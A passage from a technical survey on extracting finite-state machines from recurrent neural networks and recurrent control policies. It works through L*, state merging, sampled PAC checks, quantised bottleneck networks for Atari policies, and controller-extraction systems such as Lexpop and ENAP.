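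The result is also less general than the network's size suggests. The network's 1,000 units had fixed random weights, and training changed only the layers that turned the hidden state into a prediction. The random weights made the trace of each word fade by roughly 30% per step in the long run, so the hidden state mostly reflected recent words, as in the untrained networks discussed above. The experiment therefore shows that CrySSMEx can handle 1,000 dimensions, but it is weaker evidence about whether the algorithm could find a fact that a trained network of that size had stored for hundreds of steps.

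### Training the network to have discrete states

The state space is easier to divide if the network has been trained to make its hidden states more discrete. The most direct way to do this is with the step function that Zeng, Goodman and Smyth used, which limits a network with d units to 2^d states. However, a step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient training can't determine which way to change the weights and needs a substitute for the slope.

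*State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* uses a softer constraint. After each update, the network compares its new hidden state with a fixed number of learned vectors, called centroids, and moves to one of them or to an average weighted towards the nearest. Extraction then only requires counting the moves between centroids, but this method did not produce the correct DFA for the fifth and sixth Tomita languages.

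The number of centroids has to be chosen, as k does, but choosing too few does more harm. If k is too small, k-means gives a bad description of a network that still works. A network that has to choose one of too few centroids can't do the task. It would need at least four centroids for the running example and at least 12 to track nesting from depth 0 to 11. Using a weighted average of the centroids relaxes this limit by allowing hidden states between them, but the extracted machine leaves those states out.

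Ginn and colleagues constrain training in two ways to obtain their transducers. The first is the choice of task. Most earlier researchers trained networks to accept or reject whole strings, which gives feedback only at the end of each string. Ginn and colleagues found that this did not produce well-separated hidden states on real data. They instead align the letters of each input word with those of the output word and train the network to predict the output at every position from its hidden state and the next input symbol. This gives feedback at every position about the distinctions the hidden state must encode.

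The second constraint penalizes weight matrices that stretch the differences between vectors. They also use simple recurrent networks instead of LSTMs and GRUs because, they say, the next state in a gated network doesn't depend on the current state alone. That isn't quite right for an LSTM if its state includes the cell, or for a GRU, which has no separate cell. But they also observe that gated networks have made extraction harder in practice, which agrees with the comparisons above.

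Ginn and colleagues tested the transducers on inflecting words. The transducers inflected 76% of unseen words correctly, on average across the 22 languages reported. Transducers written by experts reached 90%, and OSTIA, a classical algorithm that builds a transducer directly from examples, reached 16%. OSTIA did better than the network-based method only in Swahili, with 57% against 53%. An expert needs about forty hours to write one transducer, whereas the search for good training settings took about a day on one graphics processor for the largest languages. The method did less well at predicting pronunciation and modernising old spellings. They suggest this is because the network reads from left to right, while the right output for a letter can depend on later letters.

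These scores compare transducers with one another, so they don't measure how much accuracy the network lost because of the constraints. If the penalty on stretching were strong enough to make every update shrink distances, the network would have the same short memory as the untrained networks discussed above and could not solve the running example for strings of every length. A milder penalty may hardly matter for inflection, because words are short.

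## How can a machine be extracted without dividing the space in advance?

Most of the methods so far start from the hidden states and rely on the regions being groups of equivalent states. An algorithm can instead start from the network's outputs, look for strings that distinguish two states, and build the machine from those strings. It then needs the hidden states only to check the result, if at all.

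### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin published the L* algorithm in 1987, a few years before researchers began to extract machines from networks. It learns an unknown regular language from a teacher who can answer two kinds of question:

- **Membership query:** is this string in the language?
- **Equivalence query:** does this DFA accept exactly the language? If not, the teacher must give a counterexample, a string that the DFA gets wrong.

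The algorithm keeps its results in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix, each column to a suffix, and the entry records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. Prefixes with different rows can't lead to the same state, and the algorithm treats prefixes with the same row as one state until a counterexample separates them.

In the running example, the table starts with one column, for the empty suffix. The empty string is in the language and 0 is not, so the machine needs at least two states. The algorithm also fills in a row for each state's prefix extended by one symbol, because these rows give the transitions. Once every extended row matches the row of some state, the table is called closed and the algorithm proposes a machine.

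The first proposal has one accepting and one rejecting state. It treats every rejected prefix like 0, so from the rejecting state a 0 leads back to the accepting state and a 1 changes nothing. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample 11, which is in the language but which this machine rejects. The machine reaches the same state after 0 and after 1, but appending 1 to each gives 01, which is not in the language, and 11, which is. The suffix 1 therefore becomes a new column, and the prefix 1 gets its own state.

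The second proposal has three states but still confuses 0 with 01, and as a result it accepts 010. When the teacher returns 010, the algorithm adds the suffix 0 as a column, because 00 is in the language and 010 is not. This gives 01 its own state and completes the table:

| Prefix | Alone | Followed by 1 | Followed by 0 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject | A |
| 0 | reject | reject | accept | B |
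| 1 | reject | accept | reject | C |
| 01 | reject | reject | reject | D |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | A |
| 10 | reject | reject | reject | D |
| 11 | accept | reject | reject | A |
| 010 | reject | accept | reject | C |
| 011 | reject | reject | accept | B |

The table has two different rows if we look only at the first column of answers, three if we look at the first two columns, and four if we look at all of them. To find where D goes on reading a 0, we add a 0 to its prefix 01 and see that the row for 010 matches C. The third proposal is the correct DFA, and reaching it took membership answers for 19 different strings and three equivalence queries.

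Versions of L* differ in how they use a counterexample, and the one described here follows Weiss and colleagues. For every two states in a proposed DFA, L* has tested a string that distinguishes them, so the proposed DFA can't have more states than the minimal one. Each counterexample adds at least one state. L* therefore needs at most n equivalence queries to learn a language whose minimal DFA has n states.

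### The network as teacher

We can easily answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because no finite number of runs covers every string. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately by building a second, rough description of the network and comparing it with the candidate machine from L*.

The rough description starts with the whole state space as one region. The algorithm explores it breadth-first, as in the grid method, and follows the same strings through the proposed DFA. This pairs each region with a DFA state. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

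- The network and the DFA disagree about a string that the search has reached. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the DFA.
- The search pairs one region with two different DFA states. The DFA is minimal, so some continuation gets different answers from these two states. The algorithm adds this continuation to the strings that led to the region and runs the network on them. If the DFA is wrong about any of them, it has found a counterexample. If not, the network really does distinguish the hidden states, so the algorithm splits the region and starts the search again.

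The tanh network from the earlier sections starts in hidden state (0.65, 0.65) and moves to (−0.86, 0.86) after reading a 0. Both points belong to the same region when there is only one, but the first DFA that L* proposes puts them in different states. The empty string is the continuation that separates those states. The network, like the DFA, accepts the empty string and rejects 0, so the region was too coarse and the algorithm splits it.

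A support-vector classifier makes the split. It finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the new hidden state and those already in the region, and the version used here allows the boundary to curve. Each split adds one region, however many units the network has, which avoids the growth in the number of regions that made the grid impractical.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because the network has classified that string. But the search can still stop too early. Suppose L* has proposed the three-state machine, and the partition has one region for A, one for C, and one shared by B and D. The three-state machine also treats B and D as one state, so no conflict occurs and the search accepts a machine that misclassifies 010.

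Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against this. First, they supply one accepted and one rejected string to check against every proposed machine. Second, they make the first split much finer than the later ones, cutting the space along the ten units on which the conflicting hidden states differ most, into up to 1,024 regions. These precautions failed in one of their 54 extractions from networks trained on random languages, when the search accepted a two-state machine for a network trained on a language with five states.

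### Results with up to 500 units per layer

A third of those experiments used random languages over three letters, each with a minimal DFA of ten states. Weiss and colleagues trained three two-layer GRU networks of each size and limited each extraction to 30 seconds.

| Units per layer | States in the three machines | Average fidelity at 1,000 symbols | Runs stopped by the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
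| 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.9% | 3 |
| 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 500 | 10, 10, 10 | 99.9% | 3 |

Eight of the nine machines have 10 or 11 states. The largest networks carry 1,000 numbers from step to step, far too many for a grid. In the six runs that reached the time limit, the algorithm returned the latest machine L* had proposed without finishing the comparison. The evidence for those machines is therefore their agreement with the network on random strings.

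The results were less consistent for LSTMs. With 500 units per layer, the machines had about the right number of states (9 or 10), but their average fidelity at 1,000 symbols was only about 93%.

Balanced parentheses are a better test of the search, because random strings over 28 symbols are rarely balanced if they contain any parentheses. Weiss and colleagues ran L* on the GRU from the previous section for 400 seconds, first with their own search for counterexamples and then with random strings. Their search found (()), then ((())), and each new counterexample let L* add one more level of nesting, up to depth 8. The resulting machine agreed with the network on 99.98% of its training strings. Random sampling took 33 seconds to find one useful string beyond the first and reached only depth 2, with 87% agreement.

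The search for mistakes in the extracted machine also found one in the network. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly.

### When the network has learned the wrong language

The same thing happened sooner with an LSTM trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses. It correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but the search soon found that the network also accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which has an @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample apart from the one the researchers had supplied.

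L* could not produce a useful machine for this network. After 178 seconds it proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next round ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA can describe what the network had learned.

Another LSTM had to recognise strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. L* proposed the correct DFA for this language within ten seconds, but the search rejected it 85 seconds later because the network wrongly accepted aca11. After 400 seconds the machine had 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of the sampled strings. Both extractions were unfinished and both machines had over 100 states, so only a separate fidelity test could show that the earlier machine was nearly useless while this one was accurate, though unwieldy.

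A few mistakes by the network can make the extracted machine much larger. Suppose a network answers the running example correctly except that it rejects one string it should accept, 01100110. An exact DFA has to track whether the input so far matches the beginning of that string. This takes nine extra states, one for each beginning from the empty string to all eight symbols, so the machine grows from four states to 13. L* cannot dismiss the mistake as noise, because it is designed to find an exact match. If the network makes many unrelated mistakes, the machine has to reproduce them all.

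This is why extraction time depends on the complexity of the network's behaviour. According to the extended version of Weiss and colleagues' paper, the running time of L* is polynomial in the number of states of the minimal DFA, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. The number of units affects only how long each run of the network and each split takes. For five-state languages over three letters, extraction from a GRU took 1.7 seconds on average with 50 units per layer and 7.0 seconds with 500.

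The guarantee also assumes that the network's language is regular. Marzouk points out that it might not be, even if the network was trained on a regular language and generalises well. L* can then keep adding states forever. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with KV, an alternative that takes n rounds to learn a DFA with n states. They say these smaller steps make it possible to stop early when the behaviour turns out not to be regular.

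A stalled extraction alone doesn't show whether the network has learned the task badly or the task is complicated, but the counterexamples can help. If the network misclassifies one under the intended language, as with 25.net, the extra complexity comes at least partly from the network. If it classifies them all correctly, the problem may just be that the proposed machine doesn't match the network yet.

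### Merging states from a sample

L* needs a network that it can question as often as it likes. Merrill and Tsilivis, in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, instead work from a fixed sample of strings, and their method needs no equivalence queries. It has three steps:

1. Build a prefix tree, a machine with a separate state for every beginning of every string in the sample. Each state carries the network's answer and its hidden state at that point.
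2. Merge two states if the network gives the same answer in both and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction. The standard setting requires the cosine of the angle between them to exceed 0.99.
3. Convert the result into a DFA if merging has made it nondeterministic, and minimise it.

The tree alone can accept only strings in the sample. Merging creates loops, which allow the machine to handle strings of any length.

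The nine prefixes in the observation table form a prefix tree, so we can try the method on them with the tanh network. The hidden states for the empty string, 00 and 11 are (0.65, 0.65), (0.94, 0.94) and (0.94, 0.94). These states point in the same direction and the network accepts all three strings, so the three prefixes merge into A. The other six merge in pairs into B, C and D. This gives the same DFA that L* found by comparing answers.

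Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on simple recurrent networks with 100 units. With 300 strings, it found the correct DFA for the first six Tomita languages in every run. For the seventh, it found the correct DFA in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. About 25 strings were enough for the fifth language. K-means with 20 clusters also recovered the first six, so the method's advantage on this benchmark comes from the seventh language, where k-means was 57% accurate.

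The method still assumes that similar vectors have the same meaning. With a similarity threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.99, it merged too many states on the second Tomita language and produced a machine that accepted only the empty string. The method has no way to undo a bad merge, so a strict threshold is safer, just as too many clusters do less harm than too few.

A threshold of 0.99 suits a network whose tanh units have saturated, so that every unit is close to 1 or −1. If two fully saturated states differ in just one of 100 units, the cosine between them is 0.98, so the threshold merges only states that agree in every unit. Merrill and Tsilivis prove a version of this that also covers nearly saturated states.

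They also found that training a network beyond the point where it makes no errors can make it easier to read. On the sixth language, a network got every validation string right after 2 passes through the training data and again after 20, but extracting the correct machine took far fewer strings after 20. For the first six languages, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued, despite some sharp jumps upward. Hidden states that stood for the same thing seem to have moved closer together during the extra training.

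Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that the weights keep growing and push the units further into saturation, and the weights of their networks did grow. This explanation fits the finding by Oliva and Lago-Fernández that noise during training saturates the units and produces stable clusters. Accuracy is a poor guide to when a network is ready for extraction, since two equally accurate versions can differ in how compactly they store their states.

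### Other ways to look for counterexamples

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, keep L* and the growing partition but replace the support-vector classifier with something simpler. When two hidden states h₁ and h₂ need separating, they put a flat boundary halfway between them:

(h₂ − h₁) · x = (h₂ − h₁) · (h₁ + h₂)/2

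Each point in the region is then assigned to whichever of the two hidden states is nearer, so no classifier has to be trained. Nine of the 27 LSTM extractions finished before a ten-second limit using these boundaries, compared with five using support-vector classifiers.

The networks had one layer of 16 units, and each learned one of 27 regular languages. The extracted machine agreed with the network on all test strings for 25 LSTMs and 23 GRUs. However, the test set for two-letter languages consisted of all strings of up to 15 symbols, and the search for counterexamples covered the same range. The scores therefore don't measure how well the machines work on longer strings.

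Two of the languages, each learned by an LSTM with 16 units, show that the difficulty of extraction depends on the network's behaviour. A DFA needs only five states to check whether the third symbol of a string is 0, and extraction recovered all five. Checking whether the fifth symbol from the end is 1 takes 32 states, because the DFA has to keep track of the last five symbols. The LSTM classified 99% of strings correctly on this task, but when extraction ran out of time, the extracted DFA had 28 states and agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of strings.

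Their result for the running example also shows that an extracted machine can have the right number of states and still accept the wrong language. The LSTM and the GRU each classified only 83% of strings correctly. The machine extracted from each network had four states, the right number for the intended language, and agreed with its network on every test string. But according to their precision scores, only half of the strings these machines accept are in the intended language. A network that accepted every string of even length would get the same scores, although that rule needs only two states.

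We can also look for counterexamples without using the hidden states. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) do this in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* by combining automata learning with conformance testing, which engineers use to check whether a device behaves like its specification. Here the proposed machine serves as the specification and guides the choice of test strings. They report that this method found counterexamples to machines extracted by other methods. It works for any type of network because it needs only the network's answers.

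A classical form of conformance testing builds each test string from three parts: a string that leads to some state of the proposed machine, a few more symbols, and a suffix that distinguishes states. To test the three-state proposal in the running example, we can take 0, which leads to B, add 10, and use the empty suffix. This gives 010, the counterexample that L* needed.

This kind of testing can prove that the proposed machine is correct if we know a limit on the number of missing states. If the true minimal DFA has at most k more states than the proposed machine, and the proposed machine passes every test with up to k + 1 symbols in the middle, then it is equivalent to the network. But we rarely know k, and each additional missing state we allow for multiplies the number of tests by roughly the size of the alphabet. For the e-mail network, which has 38 symbols, allowing for three missing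 states instead of none would take about 55,000 times as many tests.

### How hard is it to prove equivalence?

Weiss and colleagues described an exact equivalence check as probably intractable. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that the check is impossible for one class of networks, which have one layer of ReLU units with unlimited precision. These networks assign each string a weight by multiplying the probabilities of its symbols, and the machines they are compared with are also probabilistic.

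The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer for all programs. A ReLU network with unlimited precision can simulate any program, and we can build it so that one unit stays at 0 until the program halts and then becomes 1. While that unit is 0, the network gives probability 1/2 to the letter a and 1/2 to the end of the string. A one-state machine can give these same probabilities at every step. The network and the machine are therefore equivalent if and only if the program never halts, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also solve the halting problem.

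Comparing only strings up to some length m is possible, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that can be solved in exponential time. This result measures difficulty by the number of digits in m, which makes it less of an obstacle at moderate lengths. The network in the proof reads only the letter a, so we could try all 1,001 strings of up to 1,000 symbols. With two letters, trying every string soon becomes impractical because the number of strings doubles with each extra symbol.

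They also study an approximate comparison, which tests whether the network and the machine ever differ by more than some amount c in the probability they give to a string. If both define proper probability distributions, an algorithm can decide this by going through the strings until those left over have a total probability of less than c under each model. None of the remaining strings can then differ by more than c. If the strings are limited in length, the problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm works in every case.

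The NP-hardness result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision. But the network in that proof has two units and no memory. The difficulty comes from the probabilistic machine, which encodes a logical formula and can follow many paths on the same string. The proof therefore doesn't show how hard it is to compare a network with a small deterministic machine.

Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open the case closest to DFA extraction, in which the network accepts a string if the string's weight reaches a threshold. Part of the answer seems to follow from an earlier theorem they cite, that no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network of this kind gives any string a weight above a given threshold. If only weights above the threshold count as acceptance, this is the same as deciding whether the network is equivalent to a DFA that rejects every string.

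Equivalence between a DFA and a network running on a real computer is decidable in principle, because limited precision gives the network a finite number of states. That number is usually far too large for this to help in practice.

### What a sampled check guarantees

Researchers can instead draw random strings and settle for a statistical guarantee. Suppose the machine and the network disagree on a share ε of strings, or more, under some way of drawing them. The chance that N independent strings all miss the disagreement is at most

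(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN)

To keep this chance at or below δ, we need N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ) strings. For a disagreement rate of 0.1% and a 1% risk of being wrong, this comes to 4,606 strings. The number doesn't depend on the number of units or the size of the machine. L* may submit many proposals, and each one is another chance for a bad machine to pass, so later proposals need larger samples. If we halve the permitted risk with each proposal, starting at 0.5%, the tenth needs about 11,500 strings.

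This type of guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC). Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, combines this guarantee with L* for networks trained on regular and context-free languages. *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* says that one reason to learn a DFA from the network is that test-set accuracy provides no provable guarantees.

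The guarantee applies only to strings drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose the e-mail network wrongly accepted every string made of two letters or digits followed by .net. There are 1,296 such strings among about 3 billion strings of six symbols, so a random six-symbol string would be one of them about once in 2.3 million draws. A machine that correctly rejected all of them would differ from the network, yet pass a check with 4,606 random strings almost every time. Drawing strings that resemble real addresses would help, but only with mistakes that someone has thought to test for.

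For some purposes, we don't need the whole machine to be right. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* describes a method that learns a DFA from the network to check one chosen property, such as a rule that certain strings must never be accepted. A model checker, a program that examines every path through a finite machine, searches the DFA for a string that violates the property. If it finds one, we can run the network on that string to see whether the network violates the property too, and repeat a loop in the DFA to look for longer strings with the same fault. If it finds none, we know only that the DFA has the property. The network may still violate it on a string where the two disagree.

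## How is a recurrent control policy turned into a finite-state machine?

A control policy chooses actions, such as the moves in a video game or the thrust of a robot's motors. At each step, a recurrent policy receives an observation, updates its hidden state and outputs an action, which affects the next observation. The aim is to extract a Moore machine that outputs these actions.

The extraction methods described so far don't apply directly, because they assume a finite alphabet of input symbols. A policy often observes camera images or sensor readings, which rarely repeat exactly. An 80-by-80-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has 256^6400 possible values, and a transition table would need a column for each. We therefore have to make both the memory and the observations discrete.

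### The quantised bottleneck

Koul and colleagues use the same device for both. Their quantised bottleneck network is a kind of autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted middle layer (the bottleneck). Here each bottleneck unit can take only three values:

b(x) = D(quantise(E(x)))

The encoder E turns a vector x into numbers between −1 and 1, the quantising step rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, and the decoder D reconstructs x from the rounded numbers. The rounded numbers form a code, and all vectors with the same code count as one discrete state. For the tanh network in the running example, two bottleneck units would be enough, with the codes (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) for A, B, C and D.

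The obvious way to keep the encoder's output between −1 and 1 is to end it with tanh. But tanh is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1, so small changes during training easily move a unit away from zero and the middle value is hard to learn. Koul and colleagues use this function instead:

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

At zero, the first term has a slope of 1.5 and the second a slope of −1.5, so φ is flat there. It still approaches 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. An input of 0.25 gives 0.24 with tanh but only 0.05 with φ. If we round to the nearest level, inputs between about −0.55 and 0.55 get the code 0 with tanh, while inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 get it with φ.

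Rounding causes the same problem for gradient training as the step function discussed earlier. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds values when the network computes an output, but treats rounding as if it left them unchanged when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights.

### From the network to the machine

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Train an ordinary recurrent policy.
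2. Run it, and at each step record the hidden state and the features, which are the vector that the network's first layers compute from the observation.
3. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features.
4. Insert both into the network. The feature autoencoder goes between the first layers and the recurrent layer, and the other goes into the loop that carries the hidden state to the next step.
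5. If performance drops, fine-tune the modified network on the original network's recorded runs.
6. Run the modified network, give every distinct code a number, and record each transition in a table with a row for each memory code and a column for each observation code.
7. Minimise the machine, and merge observations that have the same effect in every state.

In step 5, the modified network learns to match the probabilities that the original gave to each action. Koul and colleagues found this much more stable than training it only to choose the same action. The probabilities contain more information than the choice, since a network that gives left 51% and right 49% makes the same choice as one that gives left 99% and right 1%.

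Koul and colleagues tried training a network with three-level memory from the start, but could not get good performance on Atari games.

Each inserted autoencoder decodes a given code into the same vector every time, so the memory code and the observation code together determine the next memory code. The modified network therefore meets the transition condition automatically, while a partition made by clustering may not. We still need to check whether the modified network behaves like the original.

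### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial environments whose minimal machines they already knew. Each environment is always in one of four modes, and the policy has to choose the action that matches the current mode. The policy can't see the mode and observes only a number between 0 and 1.

In Amnesia, the mode changes at every step and the number reveals it, so the policy needs no memory. In Blind, the number is random, but the modes follow a fixed sequence that the policy can learn and count through. In Tracker, a mode can last several steps and the number reveals it only on the first, so the policy must remember the mode and count the steps to know when the next useful number will arrive.

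| Environment | States in the minimal machine | Observations | Settings that gave this machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 4 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Blind | 10 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Tracker | 10 | 4 | 3 of 4 |

The policies were GRU networks with 8 units, and the four settings paired a memory bottleneck of 4 or 8 units with an observation bottleneck of 4 or 8 units. The one failure came from using 4 units for both, which produced a 50-state machine that scored 98%. Using 4 units for only one of them did no harm, so the errors from the two bottlenecks must have added up. In the successful Tracker runs, the modified networks used between 23 and 91 memory codes, which minimisation reduced to the correct ten states.

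The same method also extracted machines from GRU networks with 10 units trained on the seven Tomita languages. Here the input is already discrete, so only the memory needs a bottleneck. With 16 bottleneck units, the method found the correct DFA for every language except the sixth. For the fifth, our running example, the network used 316 codes, which minimisation merged into the correct four states. With 8 bottleneck units, the network for the fifth language used 192 codes, and minimisation left 115 states with an accuracy of 96%. The narrower bottleneck presumably gave the same code to some hidden states that were not equivalent.

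For the sixth language, the machines had 11 or 12 states instead of three. The network misclassified about 1% of strings, so some of the extra states may reflect its mistakes.

### Six Atari games

The Atari policies processed each image with four convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image), followed by a GRU with 32 units. To collect varied recordings for the autoencoders, Koul and colleagues let each policy play for a random number of steps and then replaced some of its moves with random ones. The ranges in this table cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

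| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimisation | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

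The machines matched or nearly matched the network in four games but scored only about half as much in Breakout. The player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first Breakout board, and the modified network never did. Koul and colleagues trace the lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders to rare situations that the autoencoders reproduced poorly. Training keeps an autoencoder's average error low, but the autoencoder can still reproduce a rare hidden state poorly, even if the whole game depends on it.

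The transition table, which has a row for each state and a column for each observation, shows whether a policy uses its memory. If every entry in a column is the same, that observation leads to the same state whatever came before. If this is true of every column, the policy is purely reactive. If all the columns are identical, the policy ignores its observations and follows a fixed sequence of actions, which engineers call open-loop control.

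The Pong policy was reactive, meaning it chose each action from the current observation alone. Its smallest machine has three states, one for each action, and ten observations. The Freeway and Bowling policies were open-loop, meaning they ignored observations. The Freeway policy moved up at every step. The Bowling policy played an opening sequence and then repeated a loop of actions, which is hard to notice by watching it play. In the other three games, the policies used both memory and observations.

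Koul and colleagues used deterministic versions of the games, where the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same images. A fixed sequence of moves can succeed there, but it would probably do worse if the game varied. It is therefore useful to find out that a policy ignores its observations, which we can't tell from a score of 60 in Bowling.

The small machines may be less faithful to the network than the large ones they came from. For Breakout, the transition table has 1,898 states and 1,874 observations, or about 3.6 million cells, and each step of play fills at most one. The minimisation algorithm can treat an empty cell as compatible with anything, so it may merge states that would behave differently in situations that never came up.

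The Pong machine seems to have ten observations because of these empty cells in the table. If the table were full and each observation always led to the same one of three states, three observations would be enough. The extra ones presumably differ only in which cells are empty. Koul and colleagues did not work out what the observations stood for in any of the games. Danesh and colleagues later returned to that question.

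### Continuous actions

Robots often need continuous actions, which must also be made discrete. In *A²*, Lu and Liu (2019) extended the method to a simulated underwater platform that has to hold its position against forces that peak 30% to 50% above its maximum thrust. They added a third autoencoder for the actions, whose four three-level units allow 81 thrust commands. With all three autoencoders, the policy earned about 12% less reward.

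They also changed how the hidden-state autoencoder is trained. It has to reproduce a hidden state after one pass and again after a second, and the second error counts ten times as much. This matters because a recurrent network feeds each reconstruction back into its next update, so small errors can build up.

The resulting machine was too large to interpret. In 400 test runs the network used 16,931 memory codes, and minimisation still left 114 states and 2,047 observations. Lu and Liu therefore kept only the six states that appeared in at least 17 of 20 runs. One was the starting state, and the other five applied full thrust along all three axes. In 14 of the 20 runs, the platform settled into a repeating cycle among them.

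These cycles may correspond to limit cycles, closed loops that the continuous hidden state follows. The six-state summary shows the overall strategy, but a single arrow can stand for many steps, so we can't use it to predict the next action.

### Controllers with guaranteed performance

An engineer may care more about guaranteed performance than about what a policy remembers. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot et al., 2026) presents Lexpop, a system for this purpose. It works on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which model environments with random transitions and rewards where the agent can only partly observe the true state. Lexpop trains a recurrent policy by simulating the model, extracts a finite-state controller from it, and then calculates exactly how well the controller performs.

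The calculation is possible because the controller has a finite memory. If the environment is in state s and the controller is in memory state n, the expected total reward from that point on is

V(s, n) = R(s, n) + Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) V(s′, n′)

Here R is the expected immediate reward, P is the probability of moving to each next pair, and the sum covers all next pairs. There is one equation per pair, so a drone problem with 520,000 environment states and a controller with three memory states gives at most 1.56 million equations, which a computer can solve. The recurrent network's hidden state can take far too many values for this method, so its performance has to be estimated by simulation.

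Lexpop has two ways to extract a controller. The first is Alergia, an existing algorithm. Like the state-merging method of Merrill and Tsilivis, Alergia builds a prefix tree from recorded runs, but it ignores the hidden states and merges two nodes if the actions that follow them are statistically similar.

The second way is to train a new network to imitate the policy's recorded actions. Its memory has a fixed number of slots, one for each state of the future controller. Hudák and colleagues designed it to avoid three weaknesses of the quantised bottleneck: the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, the memory can't change at random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients. The network scores each slot, and training uses the formula

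y = softmax((p + g)/τ)

where p holds the scores, g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and softmax turns the result into positive numbers that add up to 1. When τ is large, the memory is a blend of several slots and ordinary gradient training works. As τ falls, nearly all the weight moves to one slot, chosen with the probability that the scores give it. After training, the researchers feed in every combination of slot and observation and read off the probabilities of each action and each next slot.

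The baseline was SAYNT, a leading solver that works directly from the model. SAYNT had 30 minutes, about as long as Lexpop took in total. Higher values are better, and the values in the last two rows are probabilities of reaching a goal.

| Problem | Environment states | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Alergia controller | Gumbel controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
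| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Lexpop did better on the large problems. On rocks-16 it did clearly worse than SAYNT, mainly because the network was already much worse before extraction.

All the Gumbel controllers in the table have three memory states, but this doesn't make them easy to read. Their actions also depend on the current observation. Evade-n17 has 158,000 possible observations, so its controller may need a table with up to 474,000 entries. The maze has only 22, so its controller needs at most 66 entries.

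Hudák and colleagues also looked for controllers that work across a family of environments, judging each controller by its performance in its worst environment. Lexpop repeatedly finds the environment where its current controller does worst and adds it to the training set. The baseline, RFPG, did better on the two smallest families and worse on the largest ones. On the drone family, Lexpop's controllers reached the goal with a probability of 0.59 in the worst environment, compared with 0.01 for RFPG. This comparison is somewhat uneven because RFPG was so slow on this problem that the researchers had to limit it to a single memory state.

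In one of these experiments, on a task called avoid-large, the gap between the network and its extracted controller widened as the network improved. When the researchers let the imitating network keep a continuous memory, it matched the original. The gap therefore came from the limit of ten memory states, and the policy must have been using more memory than ten states can hold.

In general, though, Lexpop replaces the network rather than explaining it. Both extraction methods treat the policy as a black box, and the guarantee covers only the controller. If a controller with three memory states scores as well as the network, the task needs little memory, but the network may remember much more or choose different actions that earn the same reward.

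### Building a policy around a machine

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the machine part of a new robot policy. The system, ENAP, infers a Mealy machine, which attaches outputs to transitions instead of states, so the action depends on both the current state and the latest input. ENAP learns from recorded runs of an existing policy or from human demonstrations.

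ENAP first turns each camera image and robot pose into features, then clusters these into a finite alphabet of symbols. It then trains a recurrent network on the history of symbols and actions to predict the next action and symbol. The network also learns to keep its hidden state similar while the symbol stays the same and to change it when the symbol changes.

A modified version of L* builds the machine from these hidden states. The original algorithm can query any string, but a robot's recordings contain only the sequences that occurred. ENAP answers a membership query by looking up all recorded moments whose hidden states point in nearly the same direction as the hidden state in question. For an equivalence query, it checks whether each test recording fits some path through the machine whose actions are close to the recorded ones. If no path fits, the beginning of that recording becomes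 a counterexample.

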